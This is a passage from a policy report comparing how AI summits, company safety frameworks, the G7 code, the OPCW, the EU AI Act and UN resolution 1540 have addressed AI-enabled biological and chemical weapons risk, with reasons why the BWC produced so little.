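
Governments produced two main texts at Seoul. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. They supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and said they "note" safety commitments that companies had just made (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). Diplomats use "note" to acknowledge something without endorsing it.

The next day, ministers went further in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), recognising that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. This is the clearest sentence on AI-enabled biological risk that governments adopted at any of the four summits. It covers private groups and individuals, whom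 Article III of the BWC leaves out. Testers can measure how much a model helps such people, although the ministers did not say how much help would be meaningful.

The ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the BWC and Security Council resolution 1540, which concerns weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors. They qualified this with "in accordance with each state's obligations", so the sentence created no new duties for states.

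The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks became severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, described this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". That wording was stronger than the ministers' statement, in which they promised only to try to develop proposals.

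China took part in the discussions in person, according to the same press release, but is not listed as a signatory. Like China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but are missing from this one, while Mexico and New Zealand are new signatories. The British government did not explain China's absence from the list and said it looked forward to further engagement.

The Paris statement, nine months later, contained no thresholds. Governments had correctly identified the danger and chosen a sensible next step, but they did not complete it on time.

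### The companies' promises at Seoul

Seoul's stronger result came from industry. Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, each of them undertook to:

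1. assess the risks of its most capable models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it had chosen them
3. describe the precautions that would keep the risk below those thresholds
4. decide in advance what it would do if a model reached one, including "in the extreme" not developing or releasing the model at all
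5. publish a safety framework showing all this by the summit in France

A company that kept these promises would do much of what the invented rule in this reference's first section requires. No BWC or WHO text contains a request to companies as definite as these promises.

However, the commitments do not contain the word "biological". The companies promised to deal with "severe risks" and let each signatory decide which risks those were. The nearest link to the BWC is the statement that thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". The companies also limited the commitments to general-purpose models, leaving out the narrow systems that governments had included at Bletchley. A signatory could therefore release a specialised tool for designing viruses without breaching the commitments.

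The provision on outside checks is weaker still. It asks companies to explain "how, if at all, external actors" helped to assess their models and their compliance, so a signatory could satisfy it by reporting that nobody outside the company had been involved.

### Who published, and who checked

The frameworks were due by 10 February 2025. Neither host government appointed anyone to check them, so private groups did it.

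The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, graded all sixteen original signatories and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six organisations received an F.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked only whether companies had published a policy. Its undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes eleven companies that had, and NVIDIA soon became the twelfth. All but Magic and NVIDIA were among the sixteen original signatories, so ten signatories had a policy. These ten included Meta and xAI, although The Midas Project counted both as falling short, and xAI's document was only a draft. The six signatories without a policy were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of these, IBM had summarised its existing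 practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Publication then stalled. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies in its March 2025 edition and the same twelve in its December 2025 edition. By then, four more organisations had joined the commitments, bringing the total to twenty. Companies that missed the deadline received a bad grade but no other penalty.

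Biology features heavily in the policies that did appear, even though the commitments had not required it. Eleven of the twelve cover biological weapons or a wider category that includes them. Cohere's is the exception, concentrating on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discrimination. METR quotes the thresholds, and a few examples show how differently companies draw the line:

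| Company | When a model's biological ability calls for stronger precautions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them |
| OpenAI | It gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm, at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
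| Meta | It would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios the company has identified |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure the danger a model adds against a fixed past baseline. Under Meta's test, a model might count as less dangerous if a rival's product already offered the same help. Two companies could therefore reach opposite release decisions about equally capable models, the problem the ministers' shared thresholds were supposed to solve.

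METR also found conditions for halting a model's release in only nine of the twelve policies, and conditions for halting its development in only eight. Among the ten original signatories with a policy, only six had conditions for halting development. Unusually, G42 discusses biological design tools in its policy, but it says only that it needs to develop measures for them "over time".

It is harder to tell whether a company would keep its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using methods their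 competitors already used.

They found that many companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and did not say who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. Some had weakened their policies in later versions without a clear justification.

These scores cover catastrophic risks in general and do not measure how well a company guards against biological misuse. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they assessed written commitments, which may not match what a company does, and that scoring involves judgement. A careful company with a badly written policy would score poorly. Aviation is a demanding standard for an industry whose first such policy was about two years old. But the vague wording is a problem under any scoring method, because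 an outsider cannot show that a company broke a promise to consider something.

### Did Seoul cause the companies' safeguards?

There is good evidence that the Seoul summit mostly recorded what the leading developers were already doing. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind four days before the summit. METR's 2024 edition describes all three policies as detailed and records that each covered biological weapons. The Seoul commitments have much the same structure as these policies, with thresholds, tests, precautions and conditions for stopping. The British government wrote that companies would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so".

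The most visible biological safeguards also came from companies that had adopted systems of thresholds before the Seoul summit. Anthropic applied stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons assistance. OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies would probably have done the same without the summit.

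Seven of the ten original signatories with a policy published it after the Seoul summit. Six of those seven (Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) did so in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the summit's deadline. The case for the summit's influence rests on this timing, because six companies in three countries would be very unlikely to finish such documents within days of each other without a shared deadline. Amazon had published no comparable framework before. In July 2025 it released an evaluation of its Nova Premier model under the new framework, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among other risks, and concluded that the model was safe to release.

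The summits may also deserve some credit for the early policies. Before Bletchley, the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety practices, and Google DeepMind may have timed its framework for Seoul. But seven American companies had already told the White House in July 2023 that they would test for biological dangers, so the governments at Bletchley were not the first to ask for such tests.

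Seoul probably spread an existing practice to more companies and set them a deadline, but had little effect on how the leading companies handled biology. That is a real achievement for a two-day meeting with no legal powers, and it makes the Seoul commitments the best counterexample to the claim that international bodies produced nothing. The commitments name the organisations that must act and oblige them, politically, to do something observable. They fall short as an operative safeguard because covering biology is optional and nobody has the authority to check more than the published framework. Later laws in the EU and California gave such frameworks legal weight.

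### Paris and New Delhi

The French government renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and widened its subject to include jobs, energy use and access to AI. The summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI does not mention biological weapons. Its signatories praised the earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. Those commitments fell due that week, so Paris was the natural occasion for governments to ask which companies had kept them, but they did not do so in the statement.

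The United Kingdom, which had hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, refused to sign. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The United States also refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Only the British explanation suggests that a stronger passage on weapons might have helped.

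The subject no longer appeared at the New Delhi summit. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not mention biology, weapons, safety or risk, but it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The closest passage to safety is under "Secure and Trusted AI", where the participants recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. They also recognised a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks, to which someone could add a biological test.

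Most of the declaration is about giving more countries access to AI. Participants wanted cheaper access to AI resources and fewer barriers to research infrastructure, and they favoured open-source applications "where appropriate". These priorities are reasonable for a poor country that needs vaccines, and they resemble the case that developing countries make under Article X of the BWC. But the same policy would also give more people access to biological design tools, and the governments at New Delhi did not discuss this effect in their text.

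The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials sent to EU member states on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final declaration. It is almost identical to the final text and has the same omissions, so negotiators did not remove a passage on biology in those nine days. An earlier draft may have been different.

The declaration drew broad support. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations when the text came out, a day later than expected. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) soon counted 89 countries and the EU, and the ministry's list has 92 names. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris, both endorsed the declaration, but they had little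 reason not to, since it required nothing of them. Companies also made new commitments at New Delhi on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages, but neither concerned biological misuse.

### The G7 code of conduct

Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, drawn up through its Hiroshima AI Process. The first of the code's eleven actions is to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Under this action, organisations commit to pay attention, "as appropriate", to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks when they design their tests. The code gives the example that, in weapons development and use, AI could "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors".

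The G7 code's biological clause is older than the Seoul ministers' statement and closer to a developer's daily work, because it concerns testing that a company does itself, while the ministers spoke only about what a model might do. The leaders at Seoul also referred to the code in their own declaration, according to the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But each company decides what attention to biological risk is appropriate, and the G7 set no level of risk at which a company must withhold a model.

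The G7 clause also borrows its wording. It closely follows the commitments of July 2023, in which the seven American companies agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, including how AI could lower barriers to weapons development. The G7 version adds nuclear risks and non-state actors. Because the sentences can be compared directly, this is stronger evidence of copying than anything at Seoul. For companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the code restated a promise they had already made to the US government.

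The G7 code may have mattered more to companies elsewhere. In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary scheme for organisations to report how they apply the code, and in April it published the first reports, from twenty organisations. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT. The reports follow a common questionnaire about how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems, governs itself, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content and invests in research.

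Readers can therefore compare companies' answers to the same questions, which the Seoul frameworks do not allow. The form is less helpful on biology because it asks about risk in general. A developer may describe its biological tests in detail, mention them briefly or leave them out, and the subject is barely relevant to many of the organisations that report. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Large companies still have some reason to be accurate, because it would be embarrassing if a journalist or former employee exposed a false or empty answer.

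Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had policies on biological testing long before February 2025, so the scheme did not create the testing they reported. It made existing practice easier to find and may have prompted smaller organisations to write theirs down for the first time. It is unclear whether the scheme led any of them to begin testing for biological misuse.

### The United Nations and the two largest AI powers

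The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries to build their capacity. Neither mentions biological weapons, and both exclude military uses of AI. Another resolution that December dealt with the use of AI by armed forces. Most worries about AI and biology centre on a private individual with a commercial chatbot, who fits poorly into this division between sustainable development and military use.

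In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution again excludes military matters and does not single out biology. The panel may still take up misuse of civilian models, since its task is to assess AI's risks as well as its benefits. Its annual summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it could report that chatbots give dangerous help to novices but could not recommend that governments require tests. The experts in the BWC's proposed advisory mechanism, by contrast, could make recommendations.

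In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, briefed the Security Council. The Council can bind every UN member, as it did with resolution 1540, so it is one of the few bodies that could require governments to act on a warning about AI and biology. A briefing gives governments information but imposes no duty on them, and any permanent member can veto a resolution that might follow.

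The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI the same month. This matters because the two countries are home to most of the leading developers, and because China was absent from the one summit text that named biological weapons. Talks between two governments also avoid the BWC's need for agreement among 189. The two governments could agree on a common test for biological assistance, or warn each other when a model fails such a test. As announced, however, the dialogue commits them only to talk. Like President Trump's 2025 verification pledge, it sets no requirements for testing or releasing models.

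### The texts compared

Political texts can be "in force" only in the sense that participants have adopted them and not withdrawn them, and the table uses the term in this broad sense.

| Text | Is it in force? | Who must act? | What must they do about AI-enabled biological risk? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Yes, as a voluntary code | Developers that choose to follow it | Give biological risks appropriate attention in testing | Nobody |
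| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes, politically | Governments, in general terms | Nothing definite | Nobody |
| Seoul Declaration by leaders (2024) | Yes, politically | Governments, in general terms | Nothing definite | Nobody |
| Seoul statement by ministers (2024) | Yes, politically | The signatory governments | Try to develop proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit | The public could see whether proposals appeared |
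| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Yes, as a voluntary pledge | Sixteen named organisations, later twenty | Publish thresholds for severe risks and withhold models that exceed them, with biology optional | Anyone can check publication, but nobody has authority to check compliance |
| General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI (2024) | Yes, as recommendations | States, in general terms | Nothing definite | Nobody |
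| OECD reporting scheme (2025) | Yes, voluntarily | Organisations that choose to report | Describe how they handle risks, with biology optional | Readers can compare the answers, which the OECD does not audit |
| Paris statement (2025) | Yes, politically | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Yes | The panel's experts and the governments taking part | Assess or discuss AI in general, with biology optional | The General Assembly, from the panel's reports |
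| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Yes, politically | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |
| Security Council briefing (2026) | No, since a briefing decides nothing | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |
| US–China dialogue (2026) | Announced | The two governments | Talk, with no duty on biology | Each other |

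## Comparison with bodies that acted on AI and weapons risk

Nothing the BWC, the WHO or the summits produced passes all four questions for a safeguard. Other bodies took up AI and weapons in the same years, and comparing them with the BWC may help to explain why it produced so little. The AI record of a similar body that has inspectors or can vote is a rough test of whether those powers make a difference. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the BWC's sister treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The European Union can make law for companies, and in 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every country to keep biological weapons from non-state actors.

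Three cases cannot prove much. The OPCW differs from the BWC in staff, money, voting rule and the industry it deals with, so its results alone cannot show which difference mattered. The EU is not a disarmament body, and its 27 members already share a court and a market. Choosing bodies because they acted also leaves out any that had the same advantages and did nothing. The comparison is more useful for ruling out explanations. For example, if a body with binding powers set no rule on AI, binding powers alone cannot be enough to produce one.

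### Inspectors for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 states parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. These states must declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals and let inspectors visit them. The OPCW, which carries out the inspections, has about 500 staff, while the BWC's office has four.

The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Only 11 were at sites in the most dangerous category, while 130 were at plants that the treaty covers because they make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals. Many private firms with no connection to weapons are therefore used to inspectors. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026, but the Director-General warned that travel costs and poor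 security might make that impossible.

Inspectors also depend on the cooperation of the country they visit. In January 2026 a team went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. Officials told the team that the cylinders were gone, and said the next day that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. In Sudan, where other governments alleged that chemical weapons had been used, the Director-General said his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative".

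Part of AI-enabled biological risk falls under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because toxins are both biological and chemical. The treaty's list of the most dangerous substances includes two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) replied that the treaty covers the use of any toxic chemical to kill, whether the chemical comes from an animal or a laboratory, and that the BWC could also deal with the case. In October the United Kingdom supported a plan for a network of laboratories to identify such toxins, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

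The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules apply to chemicals and the places that handle them. A software company whose model proposes new toxins has nothing to declare, and OPCW inspectors have no right to test the model.

### How the OPCW set up its AI group

The OPCW takes scientific advice from a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts. The Director-General appoints them from candidates nominated by states, but they do not speak for their governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows the Director-General to set up a temporary group of experts after consulting the board, without a vote by states. Under the October 2025 draft for the BWC's proposed advisory mechanism, by contrast, one government could stop such a group.

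According to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the board discussed AI at a workshop in 2017, gave it a section in a 2018 report and held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In April 2024 the Director-General, Fernando Arias, met ten outside experts. AiXist (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with extreme risks from AI, lists IBM and Google DeepMind among the organisations at that meeting.

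The board recommended a working group in 2024, according to the OPCW (2025), and Arias announced it that July. The group's mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. In the meantime, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference on AI in Rabat with 190 participants from 46 states parties.

The group had 15 members from 14 states parties. They included employees of Google DeepMind, the chemical software company Chemical.AI and a Chinese government research academy. They met in the Netherlands in April and September 2025 and in Shanghai in June, with online meetings in between, and heard 26 presentations. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the work and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, so political rivalry did not prevent these governments from supporting technical work on AI and weapons.

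### The evidence and the advice

One presentation described an experiment on the kind of misuse that concerned the group. Mariella Steinöcker of the Vienna University of Technology had studied with an Austrian army centre whether non-state actors could make chemical weapons with AI and a simple laboratory. She tested six AI programs on planning routes to two controlled ingredients by working backwards from each finished molecule to simpler starting materials.

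The programs proposed 34 routes, which she assessed for feasibility, safety, cost and the skill they required. Several seemed to need only basic laboratory skills. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), she then tried two routes for each ingredient. Some reactions worked, but others failed because the result was not reproducible, the technical standard was too low or the AI suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that a plausible route may fail in the laboratory. It cannot show how far a novice would get with a finished weapon, because it covered only four routes, stopped at ingredients and was carried out by a trained chemist.

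The members who studied automated laboratories were similarly cautious. They thought the immediate danger was limited because most of these laboratories were still used for research and development, and because handling toxic chemicals required a good deal of human expertise.

The group's final report, which CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* dates to 3 March 2026, contains sixteen recommendations. The group found that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. It also warned that remotely operated laboratories might remove some of the usual signs of a weapons programme. It concluded that the field was changing too fast for a single assessment to be enough.

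Half of the recommendations are about the OPCW's own operations. The group wanted the OPCW to hire data scientists, use AI to read states' declarations, build a secure chatbot and train inspectors with simulations. One of these eight recommendations, that staff use AI to look for unfamiliar routes to chemical weapons, also deals with new threats.

The advice on preventing misuse by others is less demanding. The OPCW should:

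- keep a list of companies that offer AI software for planning chemical synthesis, especially software that anyone can use without identity checks
- make those companies aware of the treaty and build partnerships with AI developers and scientific journals
- develop warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries
- teach governments to recognise misuse

The sixteen recommendations do not include a government requirement that developers test their models. In September, one subgroup had discussed adapting existing AI governance into "guardrails for high-risk AI applications", particularly generative models that could be misused. The final recommendations refer only to the OPCW promoting "active governance approaches" to vendors.

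When the OPCW's Executive Council met that month, the board had not yet adopted the group's report and Arias had not endorsed it. Eighteen delegations spoke on emerging technologies, but the *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (OPCW, 2026) records no decision on the subject. India (2026) took note of the recommendations and wanted consultations on their cost and practical effects. Germany welcomed the report and the creation of a post for an AI adviser, and looked forward to "concrete steps" (Korczynski, 2026).

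The OPCW group produced only advice. If the OPCW adopted the recommendation on software vendors, its staff would have a specific task and governments could check whether the staff had done it, but the vendors would have no new duty. Even so, the OPCW published a substantial report 20 months after announcing the group, while the BWC's proposed mechanism would probably need about six years from the decision to develop it to its first report.

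The OPCW's voting rule does not directly explain this difference. Its members can take substantive decisions by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails, as they did in 2018 when they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. But the AI group could be set up without a vote, as long as the Director-General had the authority to appoint it, staff to support it and donors to pay for it.

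The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has also treated AI mainly as a tool. Its representative told the OPCW group in September 2025 that staff used AI to digitise reports, translate documents and sort public information, and were developing ways to analyse satellite images. An inspectorate has a great deal of material to process, so it would have reason to study AI even if nobody could misuse it. The BWC has no inspectors, so counting AI projects at each body would exaggerate how differently they have responded to misuse.

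### European law for the largest models

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament had approved it by 523 votes to 46, and the member governments decided by qualified majority, so no single government could have blocked it. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and sets stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. Under Article 55, the provider must:

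1. evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it behave dangerously
2. assess and reduce systemic risks
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them
4. protect the model against theft and other cybersecurity threats

In the preamble to the EU AI Act, legislators wrote that "international approaches" had identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including ways that AI could lower barriers to weapons development. Article 55 does not mention biological weapons. The preamble's wording closely follows the G7 code of October 2023, which is good evidence that a voluntary international text influenced a binding law, although the idea did not begin with the G7.

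On 10 July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how companies can meet these duties. Its safety chapter lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, including the risk that a model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, let companies decide whether to cover biology.

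A company that follows the code writes a safety framework with levels of risk and tests the model against them. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. By the time it releases the model, it sends a report on the tests and precautions to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It must also involve independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

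*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the code as voluntary guidance. According to the paper, the code concentrates on precautions before release for models whose weights anyone can download, because misuse is difficult to monitor afterwards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

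The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that put models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

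The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or ordered a model's withdrawal over biological risk in its first four months with these powers. That is too short a period to conclude that the law is not being enforced, because the Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and consider the provider's reply before imposing a fine. Earlier steps, such as requests for information, may also remain confidential. The threat of a fine could already have made companies more careful, but outsiders cannot easily check this because much of what companies send to the AI Office is not public.

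The EU rules meet the test for an operative safeguard, at least for companies that follow the code. The rules are in force, they require the providers of the largest models to evaluate those models and take precautions, and the Commission can check compliance. Companies outside the code must still reduce systemic risks, but how that duty applies to biology depends more on how the Commission interprets the Act.

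The rules are much weaker on biological design tools. The Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can produce language, or produce images or video from text. A model that produces DNA sequences would usually fall outside this definition, however dangerous its output. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A university could therefore release a powerful tool for designing viruses without having to submit a safety report to the AI Office.

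### A binding resolution that nobody has applied to AI

The Security Council adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind every member state. Countries must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must adopt and enforce laws against these actors and anyone who assists or finances them. They must also control related materials effectively, including at borders and when they are exported. The resolution therefore covers help to private individuals, which Article III of the BWC leaves out.

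UN Security Council Resolution 1540 could apply to some AI models. Its definition of related materials includes technology that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if the technology is covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or is on a country's own control list. A government that listed a dangerous biological model would therefore have a good reason to treat controlling it as part of its duty under the resolution. Listing a model is feasible, since the United States added the weights of some advanced closed models to its export controls in January 2025, although it announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The resolution does not require any country to list AI models.

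A committee of the Council's fifteen members tracks how states carry out the resolution. It works by consensus, with help from up to nine experts, and relies largely on information from governments. It has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. In 2016 the Council asked it to take note of how non-state actors might exploit rapid advances in science and technology. In November 2022 the Council renewed the committee's mandate for ten years.

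The committee does not appear to have issued any rule or guidance on testing or controlling AI models under the resolution. It could take up the subject in a review of the resolution's implementation due before December 2027. The resolution's duty binds every country, covers private individuals and long predates the current concern about AI, but it has not led to a common standard for models.

### What developers and governments could do

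Governments and companies acting alone moved faster than these bodies and showed that tests, reporting duties and precautions could be defined within a year or two. By July 2023 leading American companies had promised to test their models for biological risks. By that September Anthropic had a policy that set thresholds for stricter safeguards, which it had applied to a released model by May 2025. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Britain's AI Safety Institute was testing models before release by 2024. In April 2024 the White House published a framework for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump revoked the reporting order in January 2025 and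 ordered a revision of the DNA framework that May. In September 2025 California adopted a law, in force since 1 January 2026, that requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and allows the state to seek penalties. However, one president could undo another's order, and Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

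### The bodies side by side

| Body | Legal power | Staff | Voting rule | Access to private firms | Output on AI and weapons by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Binding treaty without formal verification | Four | Consensus | None | A draft with no specific duty on AI, and no adopted recommendation |
| OPCW | Binding treaty with declarations and inspections | About 500 | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds majority on matters of substance | Inspects chemical plants but has no right to inspect AI models | An expert report with sixteen recommendations, and a post for an AI adviser |
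| European Union | Law that binds companies directly | More than 100 in the AI Office | Qualified majority of governments and a majority in Parliament | Can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines | Enforceable duties for the largest general-purpose models |
| Resolution 1540 and its committee | Resolution that binds all UN members | Up to nine experts | Nine of fifteen votes without a veto in the Council, consensus in the committee | None | No apparent rule or guidance on AI models |

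## Explanations for the small output, tested against the record

By early December 2026, four years after the BWC's members decided to develop a science advisory mechanism, it still did not exist. The draft that would create it contained no specific duty on AI, and nothing in the public reports suggests that any delegation proposed one. The delay and the apparent lack of a proposal on AI may have different causes, since a veto, for example, could explain the first but not the second.

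At least seven explanations are plausible. They overlap, and summaries of a negotiation don't provide enough information to measure the effect of each one. But each implies that certain things should have happened in Geneva or at other bodies, and some of them did not.

### The consensus rule

If the consensus rule were the main cause of the small output, the record should include measures that most governments wanted but a few blocked, and bodies that can vote should have produced more.

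The advisory mechanism fits the first half of this explanation well, since Russia stopped the talks on it in December 2024 against the wishes of many other delegations. Iran had used the rule to weaken provisions considerably at the Review Conferences of 2016 and 2022, according to CBW Events. Guthrie writes that Iran's objections have long been about substance, while Russia's came across as procedural and meant to prevent a discussion of substance.

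The rule explains much less about AI. The delegations that asked for "technology-agnostic" wording in August 2025 were being cautious, not threatening to block the text. The rule may also lead delegations to leave out whatever they expect somebody to refuse, which is hard to confirm or dismiss because it would leave no trace. But governments did submit other proposals that were unlikely to be accepted. Russia kept pressing for declarations of military laboratories abroad, and Iran filed a paper in August 2026 on banning attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. Since fear of refusal did not prevent these proposals, it was probably not the only reason AI was left out.

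A consensus rule also cannot explain the small output of bodies that do not have one. The WHO and the OPCW can act without consensus, but neither has set a definite requirement for AI models. At the summits, a government that disliked a text could refuse to sign without stopping the others, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons, also uses the rule and is a better guide to its effects. In November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, its members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026),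 although 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol.

So consensus did not keep an AI weapon off the agenda, but it made the result much weaker than most governments wanted. Nobody made a BWC proposal on AI, though consensus might have weakened one in the same way.

### The tie to cooperation and export controls

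The dispute over cooperation could have held back science advice even if governments largely agreed on the purpose of the advice. They would have argued about money and trade, and refused to adopt the science advice and cooperation mechanisms separately.

This is close to what happened. In August 2025, delegations that cared most about security and those that cared most about development gave different reasons for wanting science advice, but neither side criticised the other's reasons. The Chair had fewer remaining questions about the science mechanism than about the cooperation mechanism. A year later, delegations reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would mirror each other, which CBW Events takes as a sign of the political link between them.

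Export controls remained the hardest part. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, followed the same session. Its *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes measurable progress on the science mechanism but deep disagreement about transfers.

This explanation accounts for only part of the delay. Negotiators also disagreed about the science mechanism itself, including conflicts of interest and who would receive the reports, and a settlement on trade would not have resolved those disagreements.

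The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own article on peaceful trade in chemicals, and its members have argued about it for years. The OPCW could still study AI because its advisory board already existed and its Director-General could appoint the study group. Such a dispute does more damage when governments have to create a new institution, since each side can withhold its consent until it gets what it wants.

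The tie does not explain the missing AI proposal. A BWC limit on who may use biological design tools would have revived the argument about Article X. But a duty to test models before release need not restrict trade, and nobody appears to have proposed that either.

### Too few people who know the subject

If a shortage of staff and expertise explains the small output, the record should include work that governments wanted but nobody could do, confused interventions, and better results at richer bodies.

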